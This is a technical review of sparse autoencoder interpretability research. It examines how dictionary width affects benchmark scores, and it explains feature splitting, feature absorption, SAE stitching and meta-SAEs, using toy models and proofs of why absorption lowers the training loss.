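The two findings are compatible. The beta used the best budget for each SAE, while the final paper used the same budget for both sizes. Saying the wider SAEs had "no clear advantage" is also a weaker claim than saying they did worse. The researchers retrained the whole suite between the two versions, so the SAEs were different.

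Chanin's measurements make it possible to try both comparisons on the same pair of SAEs.

| Latents removed | SCR, 16k | SCR, 65k | TPP, 16k | TPP, 65k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.345 |

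At equal budgets, the smaller SAE scores higher on SCR up to 50 latents. At 100 latents the difference is within the noise, and at 500 the larger SAE scores higher by about two and a half standard errors. On TPP the smaller SAE scores higher at every budget, but at the smallest budgets the scores are so close to zero that the gap means little.

The order reverses if the test removes the same share of each dictionary, such as 5 latents from the 16k SAE and 20 from the 65k SAE. The larger SAE then scores 0.263 on SCR against 0.215 for the smaller one, and 0.045 on TPP against 0.022. For this pair, removing the same number of latents from each SAE therefore accounts for much of the gap.

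The smaller SAE scores 0.410 on SCR when the best number of latents is removed, while the larger one never scores above 0.364. The larger SAE also needs about 100 latents to match what the smaller one does with 20. That difference in number would be expected if the larger dictionary divides the same concept among more latents, but division alone would not lower the best score, since removing enough of those latents should work just as well. Some of the concept may be in latents that also carry other information, so that removing them does damage too.

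The right comparison depends on the use. If a person has to read every latent before removing it, the budget is fixed and the larger dictionary is worse. An automatic procedure can remove any number of latents, so the best score over all budgets is more relevant, and the gap in that score is smaller. Removing an equal share of each dictionary's latents is a useful check on the objection, but it matches no obvious practical need, because most of the latents in either dictionary have nothing to do with gender or professions. In 2024, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues called the choice of budget an open problem, since nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for a given concept.

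### Training data, sparsity and dead latents

The available evidence suggests that undertraining does not explain the scores that fall with dictionary size, although every SAE in the controlled sweep trained on the same data and the larger ones may have needed more. In checkpoints of 16k SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues found that most of the improvement in many scores came in the first 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run, though they caution that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training. The Gemma Scope SAEs trained for much longer and show the same declines in absorption, SCR and TPP.

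More training can even lower these scores. Karvonen and colleagues note in the beta that absorption increases with training time. Chanin trained two BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 1.5 billion tokens. Their SCR scores at a budget of 10 drifted down after the first 100 million tokens. None of these experiments compares several sizes trained to convergence, so undertraining could still explain some of the difference, but it's unlikely to explain most of it.

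The main chart of width trends averages all SAEs of one type and size with an L0 between 40 and 200. Only three of the six target L0 values, 40, 80 and 160, fall in that range, so each average covers about three SAEs. Some SAE types only approximate their target, so their averages at different sizes may also include different L0 values. Scores depend on L0, so this difference could look like an effect of size. SCR usually peaks at moderate L0, TPP and RAVEL tend to rise with L0, and absorption is worse when L0 is low. Separate plots show the change from 16k to 65k at each L0, which is a better comparison. The averaged chart is meant mainly for showing trends within a type.

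Dead latents can distort comparisons of absorption. In the beta, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the newer types had made the problem significantly worse. After they improved their training method for ReLU SAEs, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They believe a high percentage of dead latents had caused the earlier result. A dead latent can't take over cases from a general one, so a 65k dictionary with many dead latents is in effect much smaller. Comparing SAEs by nominal size can therefore hide a real effect of size or create a false one.

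The results also differ between the sweep's two language models. On Pythia-160M, reconstruction follows the same trends as on Gemma-2-2B, but Karvonen and colleagues report substantially different patterns for SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption. For example, the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR disappears. They suggest that a small model represents concepts such as spelling and professions too weakly for the tests to work. This is plausible, since in their 2024 work they left the product reviews out of their Pythia-70M tests because probes on that model could barely recognise product categories. But if they are right, the controlled evidence for a decline comes from one layer of one model. Gemma Scope extends the evidence to six layers, all in models from the same family.

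### How reliable the scores are

Random variation alone cannot explain the largest gaps between sizes. Chanin used the variation between runs on the 65k SAE to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for one run of each to show a difference. For SCR, this threshold is 0.031 at a budget of 10, well below the gap of 0.113 between the two sizes, and 0.086 at a budget of 500. For TPP at a budget of 50, the threshold is 0.083, about twice the gap in the table, so only the average of several runs could show a difference. For sparse probing with one latent, the threshold is 0.035, about the same as the gap.

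These thresholds cover only the randomness of the test, not of training. Retraining an SAE from a different random start gives a different dictionary, and SAEBench's sweep has roughly one SAE for each combination of type, size, sparsity and language model. Chanin trained four closely related Matryoshka SAEs from three random starts each. On many scores, including SCR at a budget of 10 and sparse probing with one latent, a different SAE scored best for each start. A difference between two individual SAEs is therefore weak evidence. The width trends are more convincing because they recur across several types of SAE, many values of L0, and in Gemma Scope.

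Chanin's more serious objection is that SCR and TPP may not measure SAE quality at all. There had been hints of this. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained SAE did relatively well on one version of TPP, which they attributed to its having about 9,000 active latents per token. In a later study, SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model, although the researchers warn against comparing TPP between models.

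To test the scores against a known answer, Chanin made artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, trained 35 SAEs on them, and measured how closely each SAE's decoder directions matched the true ones. At a budget of 10, SCR scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with this match. At 500 the correlation was −0.64, so SAEs that had recovered the directions better tended to score worse. Even at 10, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores at a budget of 10 had almost no correlation with the match. Chanin recommends against using either score to evaluate SAEs.

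All 35 of these SAEs had 4,096 latents, so the experiment doesn't show whether SCR is a fair way to compare SAEs of different sizes. It does undermine the results at a budget of 500, including the larger SAE's lead in the table above. The width results at small budgets still support the narrower conclusion that, in most types of SAE, a fixed small set of latents from a larger dictionary removes less of what the classifier has learned. That is a practical disadvantage for anyone removing a concept by hand, even if it isn't a good measure of how well the SAE has found the model's features.

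Sparse probing did better in the audit. With one latent, its correlation with the true match was 0.70 when the task was to detect a single direction that the SAE had the capacity to learn. A newer version, sae-probes, was the most reliable test Chanin examined. It uses 113 datasets and chooses the classifier's regularisation by cross-validation. On sae-probes, the two Gemma Scope SAEs both score 0.763 with one latent. With five, the smaller SAE scores 0.806 and the larger 0.800. The larger SAE's 0.034 lower score on the original five datasets may therefore be due more to the concepts in those datasets than to a general weakness at detection.

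Chanin did not audit the absorption score because he regards it as a diagnosis of one fault, not a measure of overall quality. The decline on this metric is the most consistent in SAEBench, since it appears in every type of SAE and in Gemma Scope, but all the evidence for it comes from the first letters of words.

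## What happens to individual latents as the dictionary grows

Benchmark scores average over many latents, so they don't show how any one of them has changed. Several researchers have instead taken a latent from a small SAE and searched for its counterparts in larger ones. Larger dictionaries pick up information that smaller ones miss, but some of their extra latents break up or merge concepts that a smaller dictionary already had. A general latent can also end up with gaps that are hard to notice.

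### Latents that split

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, in a one-layer language model. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. That latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

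Of the three latents, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit latent promoted digits as the next token much less than the letter latent did, probably because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a second digit can't come straight after the first. The researchers saw no obvious rule for the third latent until they decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Together the three covered roughly what the single latent had covered, and they made distinctions that the language model itself uses.

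Latents for technical writing also became more specific as the dictionary grew. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent fires on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The 16,384-latent dictionary has a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Latents could merge as well as split between one size and the next, so they did not form a strict tree.

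Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary gives a coarser summary of the same set. If so, the exact number of latents matters less than it might seem, because a larger dictionary's latents would jointly cover a general concept even if each were finer than some users want.

Some splits fit this description well. In one Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Adding the second latent to a classifier for "starts with L" raised its F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. They don't consider this split a problem, because both latents are easy to find and some users would prefer to have both.

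### The latent that misses "short"

In other cases, the general latent fails to fire on some tokens where finer latents do. Chanin and colleagues studied this with the first letters of words, because the right answer is easy to check for every token. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activation at "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and used the rest to compare each probe with the latent whose encoder row was most closely aligned with it. No Gemma Scope SAE had latents that classified as well as the probes.

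In one SAE, at layer 3 with 16k latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "_short" (the underscore stands for a leading space), although the probe classifies that token correctly and the language model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short" such as "SHORT", fires on that token instead.

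Latent 1085 supplies the missing information about the first letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.) But on "_short" latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would have added.

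To find out whether the language model uses this contribution, they set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

where $g[l]$ is the model's raw score for the letter $l$ as its next token and $y$ is the correct letter. Without latent 1085, $m$ fell by more than 6. No other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, leaving the rest of the latent intact, and repeated the test. Setting the altered latent to zero had no significant effect, so the part of latent 1085 that matters for the model's answer is the part that carries "starts with S".

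This is strong causal evidence about a single token. Absorption is also easy to overlook, because researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. For latent 6510, those texts show the S words it fires on but not the ones it fails to fire on, so it can look as if it fires on every S word.

The example comes from one SAE of one size, so it can't show by itself what happens in larger dictionaries. To compare sizes, Chanin and colleagues counted similar cases across Gemma Scope's 16k and 65k SAEs.

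### How absorption varies with width and sparsity

Their measure is stricter than the later SAEBench score:

1. Find the main latents for a letter, using the rule that SAEBench later adopted.
2. Take the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200, use a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would lower $m$. Count the token as absorbed if the most important latent leads the next by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.
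4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The absorption rate was higher in the 65k SAEs than in the 16k ones, and higher at low L0, but showed no clear pattern across layers. The effect of width makes sense if absorption needs a suitable specific latent. A dictionary can't move "starts with S" into a latent for "short" unless it has one, and larger dictionaries have latents for rarer words. The better coverage that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's larger SAEs may thus come with more opportunities for absorption.

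Chanin and colleagues also give a proof and toy experiments in which absorption lowers the training loss. On real models, they found absorption in their own SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, with both L1 and TopK training, as well as in Gemma Scope. Those smaller experiments support the claim that absorption is widespread, but the comparison of widths uses only the two sizes of Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B.

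Sparsity changed the kind of mistake the latents made. In SAEs with low L0, the first-letter latents had high precision but low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but often failed to fire when they should have. With high L0, they fired on more of the right words but also on more wrong ones. The average F1 score was best at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50–100 in later layers. The best L0 also varied by letter. Latents for rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0, while those for some other letters did best at around 30–50.

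Absorption can account for only some of the low recall. A latent may also miss a word because its threshold is too high, or because another general latent covers part of the concept. The ablation test is designed to separate these cases from absorption, but it works only in layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter information from the word to the position where it will give its answer, so changing latents at the word no longer affects the result. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in later layers, but they can't show it with this test.

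In the layers where the measure works, it probably underestimates absorption. It leaves out tokens where the general latent fires weakly rather than not at all, and tokens where several specific latents share the absorbed direction without one clearly dominating. The researchers chose these strict rules to show that absorption happens in real SAEs and affects what the language model does, which matters more for their argument than an exact rate.

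### How "Lily" disappears from a latent for female words

Bussmann and colleagues follow one concept from a smaller dictionary to a larger one. They trained SAEs with between 30 and 10,000 latents on a four-layer language model that had itself been trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires consistently on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue".

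The corresponding latent in the SAE with 1,000 latents still fires on female words generally, but no longer on "Lily" and "Sue", which now each have their own latent. A user who inspects only the latent for "Lily" would see a name and could easily miss that the language model treats it as female. If the user set the general latent to zero to remove gender, the latent for "Lily" would still encode some gender information.

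This case is closer to the concepts in the erasure tests than spelling is, and it directly shows a change between dictionary sizes. Bussmann and colleagues also describe broad latents elsewhere in their TinyStories dictionaries often splitting into specialised ones at larger sizes. They don't count how often a broad latent survives intact, so the example shows that coverage can be lost, but not how common this is.

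### Which latents carry new information

A larger SAE must gain something from its extra latents, since its reconstruction loss is lower. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) introduces SAE stitching, a method for separating latents that carry new information from those that carry new versions of old information. It adds a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and checks whether reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent probably supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the two SAEs probably represent the same thing, and the combined SAE adds it twice.

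Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so they sort latents by the directions of their decoder columns. A latent with direction $d_i$ in the larger SAE counts as novel if

$$\max_j \frac{d_i \cdot e_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|e_j\|} < \theta$$

where the $e_j$ are the decoder directions in the smaller SAE. In other words, even its closest match has a cosine similarity below the threshold $\theta$. Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent. For GPT-2 small they set $\theta$ to 0.7, roughly where adding a latent changed from helping to hurting.

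One latent in an SAE with 1,536 latents fires on "with" and matches a latent in the 768-latent SAE at a similarity of 0.99. The larger SAE also has a latent for "make sure", whose closest matches in the smaller SAE, for words like "suggest" and "surely", have similarities of only about 0.35 and 0.30. When the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.77 higher than the larger one's, compared with 0.48 higher when it is inactive, so the smaller SAE seems to miss some of this phrase altogether.

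For this pair of SAEs, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the method, report what happened when they added each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller SAE on its own:

| Type of latent in the larger SAE | Adding it lowered the error | Adding it raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

By this count, 43% of the latents were novel. The post's summary gives about 35%, and Bussmann and colleagues later put the share at one-third when a dictionary doubles in size. The exact share depends on which latents the researchers count as novel. Nearly all the novel latents lowered the error, as expected, but so did about a third of the reconstruction latents. Counting every latent that lowered the error as novel would raise the share to 59%. That is probably too high, because an L1 penalty makes latents fire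 too weakly, and a duplicate could lower the error just by making up the shortfall.

Retraining alone does not explain the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so only 6% would have counted as novel. The method also worked on two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 32k latents, but there the threshold that separated helpful additions from harmful ones was 0.4. Because the threshold differs between models, comparing their shares of novel latents would be unwise.

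Adding all 657 novel latents to the 768-latent SAE lowered its reconstruction error by almost 10%. That is roughly half the improvement from using the complete 1,536-latent SAE, whose error is about 18% lower than the smaller SAE's. Some of the reduction from adding the novel latents came from a less sparse code, since each added latent can raise the number of active latents. The larger SAE is also slightly less sparse than the original smaller one, with an L0 of 39.5 compared with 35.2.

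The next step was to replace latents in the smaller SAE with their matches from the larger one. When tried alone, most swaps raised the error slightly, but almost all lowered L0. When made in sequence, after the new latents had been added, the swaps lowered both on average. The measurable benefit of splitting and merging is that the larger SAE can express similar information with fewer active latents.

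Bussmann and Leask also built SAEs by collecting novel latents from dictionaries of several sizes and retraining the decoder. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304, but this isn't a fair test of how many latents a good dictionary needs, because these SAEs used far more latents per token. A version with 10,485 latents used an average of 109.7 per token (its L0), compared with about 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. Training an ordinary SAE with a lower sparsity penalty would also have reduced its error.

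### What "Einstein" is made of

Some reconstruction latents each closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE instead of one, which suggested that the larger SAE had merged those latents. Leask and colleagues tested this with meta-SAEs. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It approximates each latent's direction as a sum of a few simpler ones, called meta-latents.

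"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and was trained on a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It represented each direction with about four meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for Android, the phone operating system, broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

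The spelling components resemble absorption. A latent for Einstein that contains "starts with E" can supply that information when a general latent for the letter doesn't fire, much as latent 1085 does for "short". But the decomposition shows only that the Einstein latent contains this direction. Absorption also requires the general latent to stop firing, which a meta-SAE doesn't test.

To check whether the descriptions made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the other four options were random latents, which would often concern unrelated subjects.

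The meta-latents resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs about the same size as the meta-SAE, which is a better reason to connect the decomposition with dictionary size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed the large SAE's directions only slightly worse. Many of the large SAE's latents can therefore be approximated as combinations of latents from a smaller SAE.

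Some of these combinations may be concepts that the language model itself represents. The model may have a separate direction for Einstein, close to those for scientists and Germany because the concepts have similar effects on its predictions. Bricken and colleagues had proposed that real features form clusters for this reason. A meta-SAE could give the same decomposition whether the model represents Einstein as a separate concept or the SAE has joined concepts that the model keeps separate. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the other 45% may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The experiment does, however, undermine the hope that latents become indivisible once the dictionary is large enough.

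### What the changes cost in use

Following single latents shows how a dictionary changes, but the harm depends on how often a change occurs and what the latents are used for. Most of the evidence covers a handful of concepts. The counts of absorption, like those in SAEBench, cover only first letters. Spelling may be an unusually bad case because every word has a first letter, so any latent specific to a word can absorb it. A concept such as the sentiment of a review depends less on a fixed list of words.

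Leask and colleagues tested their GPT-2 SAEs on two kinds of task. When they probed with a single latent on eight datasets, accuracy rose with dictionary size on some datasets and fell on others. In the TPP erasure test, which they ran on two datasets with up to 50 latents removed, scores generally fell as the dictionary grew, but not at every step. They conclude that no single width suits every purpose and recommend trying several for the task at hand. Their largest SAE has 98,304 latents, far fewer than Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest.

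Chanin and colleagues also tried to change Gemma-2-2B's output by editing first-letter latents. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and set the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average value on words that start with that letter. If the edit works, the model outputs the new letter. Edits worked better with latents from the 16k SAEs than with those from the 65k SAEs, and best at an L0 of 75–150. In layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs produced a substantial change on average, though the edit succeeded completely on some tokens and had no effect on others.

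This test links the changes in the latents to worse steering, but only on a narrow task and between two dictionary sizes. It doesn't isolate absorption as the cause, because the researchers changed only one latent for each letter, and a harmless split into uppercase and lowercase would also have weakened that edit. Changing all the main latents for a letter would help to distinguish the two explanations, since it should restore the edit's effect after a clean split but would still miss absorbed words like "short".

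## Why a lower loss can come from worse latents: toy models and proofs

In simple cases, the gap in the "starts with S" latent lowers the SAE's loss, because an SAE that leaves "short" to a more specific latent can reconstruct activations just as well with fewer active latents. More data or a better optimiser would not repair the gap in these cases. Toy models let researchers verify this exactly, because they choose the true features and can compare every latent with them. These models also show why a larger dictionary has more opportunities to make such gaps.

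### A parent, a child and one latent saved

Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features. Each feature is a unit vector in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the other three, and always appears at the same strength. One feature appears on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs, with a small L1 penalty.

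When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then changed only the second feature, which still appeared on 5% of inputs but now only on those that also contained the first. This made the first feature a parent and the second its child, just as "starts with S" is a parent of "short". In the SAE trained on this data, the child's latent added both directions, and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. The two unrelated features kept their clean latents.

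The firing rates explain the change. With separate latents, the parent latent fires on 25% of inputs and the child latent on 5%, so they contribute 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to L0. If the child latent carries both directions, the parent latent needs to fire only on the 20% of inputs where the parent appears alone. The pair then contributes 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and reconstruction is perfect either way. These sums, and those in the larger example below, are not in the paper but follow from its set-up.

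The L1 penalty falls too, though by less. If every decoder column has length 1, the child latent must fire at √2, about 1.41, to reconstruct the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. The total is 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27, compared with 0.30 for separate latents. The parent latent still never fires when the parent feature is absent, but it now fires on only 0.20 / 0.25 = 80% of the inputs where the feature is present.

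### How extra latents widen the gap

Now suppose the parent has three children, each appearing on 5% of inputs and never two at once. The parent appears alone on another 10% of inputs. A small dictionary might have a latent only for the parent, and larger ones would add latents for the children.

| Children with their own latent | Reconstruction error | L0 with separate latents | L0 with absorption | Parent latent's recall with absorption |
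|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 40% |

The error column includes a squared error of 1 whenever a child without a latent appears. (A real SAE could do slightly better by mixing the missing children into the parent latent, a separate distortion known as hedging.) With absorption, growing from one latent to four removes all the error and leaves L0 unchanged. The largest dictionary is therefore the best by these two metrics, which SAE researchers usually plot, even though its parent latent misses 60% of the cases it seems to describe.

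A parent feature appears at least as often as any of its children. If an SAE learns latents for common features first, as Anthropic's SAEs roughly did, the parent will usually get a latent before its children do. A small dictionary can therefore have an intact general latent that a larger one lacks.

If two more child latents covered the remaining 10% of inputs, the parent latent would never fire. That would be complete feature splitting, and a user looking for the general latent would find it missing. A latent with 40% recall is more misleading, because every example that activates it fits its description.

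### Using the damaged latent

In a test where half the inputs contain the parent feature, a probe on a clean parent latent gets every answer right. With one absorbed child, its accuracy is 90%. With three, it misses 60% of the positive examples, and its accuracy is 70%. A probe that can use the parent latent and all three child latents gets every answer right.

Probing results from real SAEs only partly fit this. The gap Chanin reported between the 16k and 65k Gemma Scope SAEs narrowed with five latents on SAEBench's datasets, but on sae-probes there was no gap even with one latent. SAEBench also scores whole texts, so a latent that misses some tokens may still identify the text. That may be why probing scores change much less with dictionary size than absorption scores do.

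Absorption harms erasure more directly. Setting a clean parent latent to zero removes the parent's direction from every input. When three children have absorbed the parent's direction, setting the parent latent to zero removes that direction from only 40% of the inputs that contain it and leaves it at full strength on the rest. Setting the three child latents to zero as well would remove it from the remaining inputs, but it would also delete the children, so a user couldn't remove "starts with S" from "short" this way without also removing "short".

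Absorption can therefore lower a larger dictionary's best erasure score, even when the test allows any number of latents to be removed. In Chanin's measurements, the larger SAE in the Gemma Scope pair does score lower on Spurious Correlation Removal, but we can't tell from the toy model whether absorption caused the drop.

A researcher could instead subtract the parent's direction from each child latent, as Chanin and colleagues did with latent 1085. But they got that direction from a probe trained on labelled examples, and anyone with such a probe can remove the direction from the activation without an SAE.

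The toy model gives less reason to expect trouble with steering. The parent latent's decoder column still points exactly along the parent feature's direction, so adding it to an activation has the same effect as adding a clean latent. Steering fails when the user turns the parent latent off, which does nothing on absorbed inputs, or turns a child latent up, which also strengthens the parent feature. Absorption could therefore explain why the first-letter edits on Gemma-2-2B had no effect on some tokens, since those edits relied partly on turning a general latent off.

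### The same saving without a sparsity penalty

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but it can activate only $k$ latents per input. Suppose $k = 2$ and an input contains a parent feature, its child and an unrelated feature. With a separate latent for each feature, the SAE would have to leave one out, giving a squared error of 1. If the child latent also represents the parent, two latents are enough and the error is zero. Here absorption lowers the reconstruction loss itself, because it leaves one of the two active latents free for the unrelated feature.

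Chanin and colleagues tested this with a BatchTopK SAE at $k = 2$ and twelve features. The parent appeared on 40% of inputs, its child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15%. Inputs therefore contained an average of 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features, slightly more than the SAE can represent with clean latents. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90. The trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern. This result rules out the L1 penalty as the only cause, but it does not isolate the effect of absorption on the loss, because an L0 below the true number of active features can distort latents in other ways.

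Real TopK SAEs show evidence of the same competition. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 SAEs from SAEBench on the first-letter task. In the TopK SAEs, the encoder usually gave a letter's main latent a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other latents scored higher, so the limit on active latents kept it from firing.

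This may help explain why Gao and colleagues' probe scores improved with dictionary size. Their test used values from before the TopK step, where such gaps do not appear.

### What the proof establishes

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. Let $p$ be the parent's direction, $c$ the child's, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They consider an SAE with these weights:

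| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child latent | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

When the parent appears alone, only its latent fires, at strength 1. When both appear, the input is $p + c$. The parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

This is exact for every $\delta$. The average L1 cost of the two latents is

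$$P_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + P_{\text{parent alone}}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, provided that the child ever appears. Since the reconstruction does not change, any sparsity penalty above zero favours complete absorption, however small it is. A weaker penalty reduces the incentive but does not reverse it.

With the toy model's frequencies, the formula gives a fall from 0.30 to 0.25, not to the 0.27 calculated earlier. The proof lets the child's decoder column grow to length √2, so part of the saving comes from longer columns and not from sparsity. Most SAEs hold the columns at length 1. The cost on an input with both features is then

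$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This still falls over the whole range, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so the proof's conclusion holds after the correction. L0, by contrast, drops only when absorption is complete, because the parent latent keeps firing until then, though more and more weakly.

The proof assumes that all features are perpendicular directions of equal length and appear at a fixed strength, and that the child never appears without the parent. It also assumes that the SAE has no offsets and that its other latents reconstruct everything else perfectly. The proof compares only solutions in this one family, so it does not rule out a better solution of another form. It also does not show that training will move along this path; the evidence that it ends up there comes from the toy experiments.

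Two further experiments relaxed the assumptions. In the first, the parent's strength varied from input to input. The child latent could add only a fixed proportion of the parent, so the parent latent supplied the rest. When both features had strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at only 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. In the second experiment, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone.

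Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It matters for concepts such as gender, where one feature rarely implies another without exception. The name "Lily", for example, almost always refers to someone female. In the second experiment, a near-implication weakened the general latent but did not turn it off.

### Red triangles and the unlimited dictionary

Absorption needs one feature to imply another, or nearly so. Composition can save active latents even when the features are independent.

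Suppose every input contains one shape in one colour, and all combinations of four colours and five shapes occur. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape needs 4 + 5 = 9 latents, two of which are active on every input. A dictionary with a latent for each combination, such as "red triangle", needs 4 × 5 = 20 latents, but only one is active on each input. Both reconstruct every input perfectly. With perpendicular unit-length features and unit-length decoder columns, the L1 penalty is 2 for the first dictionary and 1.41 for the second. Training with a sparsity penalty therefore favours the combination latents if the dictionary is large enough to hold all 20.

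The nine latents are better for detecting or removing "red". The larger dictionary spreads "red" over five latents, so if all combinations are equally common, each one detects only 20% of red inputs. Setting all five to zero removes red completely but also removes the shape from every red input.

Dictionaries of intermediate size give a mixture of clean and combination latents. One with 12 latents could keep the nine clean ones and add three combinations. Each combination covers one input in twenty, so together they lower the average L0 from 2 to 1.85. Each also stops one colour latent and one shape latent from firing on the inputs it covers, much as a child latent does to its parent in feature absorption.

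A user can find each combination without a separate latent for it, because a "red triangle" is present wherever "red" and "triangle" both fire. Zhang and colleagues prove a general upper limit on the number of concepts a dictionary can represent when each concept uses a small set of latents. For nine latents and at most two per concept, the limit is 9 + 36 = 45. They caution that a large number of possible sets does not guarantee useful ones, but the twenty combinations here fit easily within the limit.

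The difference grows rapidly with the number of properties. Ten independent properties with ten values each need 100 latents at an L0 of 10, but ten billion at an L0 of 1. If the dictionary could grow without limit, the sparsest perfect solution would be Gao and colleagues' lookup table, which has an L0 of 1 and a separate latent for every distinct activation, so its best latent for "red" would fire on only one red input.

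Real dictionaries can hold only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and adding one is the best use of a latent only if it lowers the loss more than adding a new feature would. In an invented example, each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss and missing a feature of strength 1 adds 1. A latent for "red triangle", which appears on 5% of inputs, means one fewer active latent each time, which lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A latent for a new feature that appears on a share $q$ of inputs lowers it by $0.9q$. The combination therefore lowers the loss more once the remaining features each appear on fewer than about 0.56% of inputs.

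A growing dictionary learns the common features first, so each new feature reduces the loss by less than the one before, while a latent for a common combination of features still reduces it by as much as it would have in a small dictionary. This is a reason to expect composition mainly in large dictionaries, if the model's features combine as often as this argument assumes.

### When latents tile a curved feature

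The examples so far treat each feature as a single direction. Some features may instead vary continuously over several dimensions, like a position on a circle, forming a shape called a manifold. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether such features could use up the latents of a large dictionary.

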